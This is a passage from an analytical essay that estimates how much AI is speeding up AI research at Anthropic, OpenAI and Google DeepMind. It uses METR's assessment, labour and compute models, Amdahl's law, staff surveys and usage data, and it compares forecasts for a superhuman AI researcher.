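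Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose AI doubles the staff's effective labour and Anthropic doubles its R&D compute in response. Research then becomes twice as fast, whereas the extra labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the doubling comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration, less than half, to AI and 36% to R&D compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

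The calculation assumes that extra chips cost no more than earlier ones. If they get more expensive, the company buys fewer of them and more of the joint gain is due to AI. But the rise would have to be steep. By the same formula, labour's part of the gain reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra chip rises by a factor of about 2.5 with each doubling of R&D compute. Doubling labour would then justify only 23% more compute.

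A stronger reply is that Anthropic's computing power was also growing very fast before October 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That growth is already part of the old pace, so compute can explain a faster pace only if R&D compute started to grow faster than before. Nobody has published figures showing whether it did. The spending totals also include the computing power Anthropic needs to serve its customers.

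Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them worth buying, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain. That broader sense may be useful for predicting next year's progress, provided the company can keep buying chips. Tadepalli's narrower sense is better for estimating the limit from the mix of tasks, because it isolates how much more the staff can do.

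### How the AI Futures Project read the result

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's doubling with its 80% and concluded that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group's own model put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

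All the forecasters involved used several methods and now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
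| Extrapolate the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it discards almost everything that had been likely under the model. That would be justified if 1.7 were a precise measurement, but an unexpected result can also mean that the measurement is inaccurate, and METR's own analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, which gave later dates because it implied slower growth.

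Other forecasters had expected much less. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in METR's estimate for all developers' models, its effect would be a speedup of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. So the size of the surprise depends heavily on which of METR's estimates one uses.

### How much of the work AI must be speeding up

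Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a much larger labour uplift. Greenblatt calculates that research must go 2.05 times as fast, because extra labour affects only two thirds of all progress. That takes 3.7 times the labour if R&D compute is unchanged.

By Amdahl's law, a labour uplift of 3.7 requires AI to speed up at least 73% of the staff's working time. The table gives the same calculation for other readings of METR's evidence, assuming in each case that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

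| Reading of METR's evidence | Overall progress due to AI | Labour uplift needed | Smallest possible accelerated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate, 1.1 | 1.08× | 1.23 | 19% |
| All developers' models, 1.4 | 1.32× | 2.04 | 51% |
| Central judgement, about 2 | 1.7× | 3.69 | 73% |
| Central judgement, with R&D compute growing as much as labour | 1.7×, including the extra compute | 2.05 | 51% |
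| Highest estimate, 2.9 | 2.52× | 8.67 | 88% |

Coding and debugging might fill half of a researcher's time, so an AI that did only those two tasks could just about account for the rows with 51%, but not for the central judgement without extra compute. Even if all the code in Anthropic's eightfold increase were as useful as the old code, Kwa's labour uplift of 2.83 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.5. To reach 1.7, AI would also have to help with work such as designing experiments, watching runs or analysing results.

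These shares are sensitive to the labour exponent, which is a guess. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.55, the central judgement requires an uplift of 2.8 and an accelerated share of 64%. With an exponent of 0.3, it requires an uplift of 11 and a share of 91%. The calculation also counts only the extra labour AI provides. If AI helps researchers choose better experiments, they could make the same progress with a smaller uplift in the amount of work they do.

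Anthropic has some evidence that the accelerated share is large and growing. In September it reported that Claude led about 26% of its R&D tasks, with people only supervising and giving high-level direction (Waldvogel 2026, *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*). In February that share was zero. If the 26% were average tasks that used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the labour uplift from them would be 1.35. The rest of any larger uplift would have to come mostly from tasks that people still lead with AI's help.

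Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A company can keep accelerating even if some parts of the job aren't getting faster, as long as AI takes on new kinds of work before the remaining human work slows everything down. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't see which tasks METR considered or how close they are to becoming a limit.

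### Surveys of staff

Companies can also ask employees how much AI helps them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 among its heaviest users of AI and a mean above 3, according to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who suspects the figures are inflated. The gap between the two implies that some people gave very high answers. By April 2026, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey was 4.

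By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.76 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's assessment. The survey figure that Greenblatt found hard to believe in April therefore looks more reasonable in November, though the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR examined employee surveys during its assessment, so its 80% may partly reflect what staff said. And if R&D compute grew along with labour, an uplift of about 2 would be enough to produce a similar speedup.

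Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier survey of its staff as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk because it had a small sample, coarse response options and problematically framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, finer response options and other data that might show a change sooner.

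METR also objected to the argument built on the survey, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and AI can speed research up substantially long before it can do that. If AI does three quarters of a colleague's work, an employee can truthfully answer that it can't replace the colleague, but Amdahl's law would still allow an uplift of up to 4. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because later evidence had shown that the model couldn't automate the most important areas of research.

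In its own survey of technical workers, METR calls survey data a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Respondents find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions, but surveys are cheap and can cover questions that nobody knows how to test any other way. Developers in METR's first trial thought they were faster when they were slower, so the size of a reported uplift is less trustworthy than a large change in answers to the same question.

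### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, shows how quickly the company's research work has changed but gives no estimate of the overall pace of progress. At the start of the year, the median researcher by usage used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 worth.

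Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This ratio doesn't imply a labour uplift of 3.1 or 4.1, because agents' hours include failed attempts and several agents may try the same thing. The count of researchers also includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort the text its agents produced by type of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every type had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, though high-level planning was still a minimal part. These are shares of text, so they understate AI's role in decisions that take only a few words, but they suggest that p, the accelerated share, has grown past coding.

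AI can remove some delays that older time-use studies would have counted as coordination, such as waiting for technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. When an agent answers such a question, the researcher waits less and the expert who would have answered can do something else.

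People still have to direct the work. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law predicts.

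The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. Greater use of agents was associated with more experiments, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the two effects are hard to separate. Tadepalli raises the same problem about Anthropic.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Experiments with other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other runs worth starting at short notice, so a shortage of chips, rather than of code, was probably holding up some of their experiments.

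### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report is the best evidence against a general doubling. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company found no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more compute and organisational investment.

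People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If AI had removed all the human work from the other 12%, and those were typical changes, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. But steering an agent for five minutes counts as human help just as much as writing half the code, so the 88% doesn't measure how much of people's time AI saves.

AI wrote 75% of new code across Google, and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. That share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. Google also reports that agents and engineers completed one complex code migration six times as fast as would have been possible a year earlier. A company can therefore triple its share of AI-written code and make large gains on particular tasks with no visible change in the pace of AI progress, as one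 would expect if coding was a small part of what determines that pace.

AI may still have helped DeepMind's researchers. A 1.2-fold speedup in overall progress might be hard to see in a noisy index, but by Greenblatt's formula it would require a labour uplift of about 1.6. Ideas may also be getting harder to find, in which case a steady trend requires ever more research effort, and AI could be supplying the increase.

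The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This sounds like a reversal of the October report, but he could be referring to newer models, or he could mean that AI contributes a lot to progress whose overall rate has not changed. Without a figure for the effect, his statement can't outweigh the index.

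### Why the companies might differ

The companies measured different things. AECI and DeepMind's index probably use different benchmarks, and each company chooses its own. A model that gets much better at well-specified tasks can raise one index but barely change another that gives more weight to open-ended work. OpenAI's figures measure activity, so they could rise at the same rate whether or not a company's models were improving twice as fast.

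The change at Anthropic may also be very recent. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only later reached twice the old one. A better coding agent takes months to affect a finished model, because researchers have to learn to use it and then train the next model. METR's data run to late October and include unreleased models, while OpenAI's usage figures end in mid-August. A company that got strong agents a few months after Anthropic could still have had a steady trend in October.

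Differences in computing power probably explain less. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You). If R&D compute followed total spending, a year of this difference would make Anthropic's research only about 1.14 times as fast relative to OpenAI's. A doubling would require a much bigger shift of chips towards experiments, and the companies don't publish enough to rule out such a shift.

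The organisation of work could matter more. At Anthropic, Claude leads a quarter of R&D tasks. DeepMind belongs to a much larger company with a lot of old, shared code. At the company that ordered its staff to double their output, AI helped far less in old code repositories than in new ones. Tool quality may also differ. Some DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Decoder. If these differences are the main cause, DeepMind could partly remove the limit behind its steady trend by reorganising and using better agents.

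METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models is the closest thing to a common measure. It lies between a doubling and no change, which could mean that Anthropic accelerated much more than its competitors, or that every company had a smaller acceleration and Anthropic's own index overstates it. Scoring each company's internal models on the same benchmarks, and recording when each model was ready, would help distinguish these explanations. To find out how much the mix of tasks contributes, the companies would also have to report R&D compute per researcher and the hours people still spent on each kind of work.
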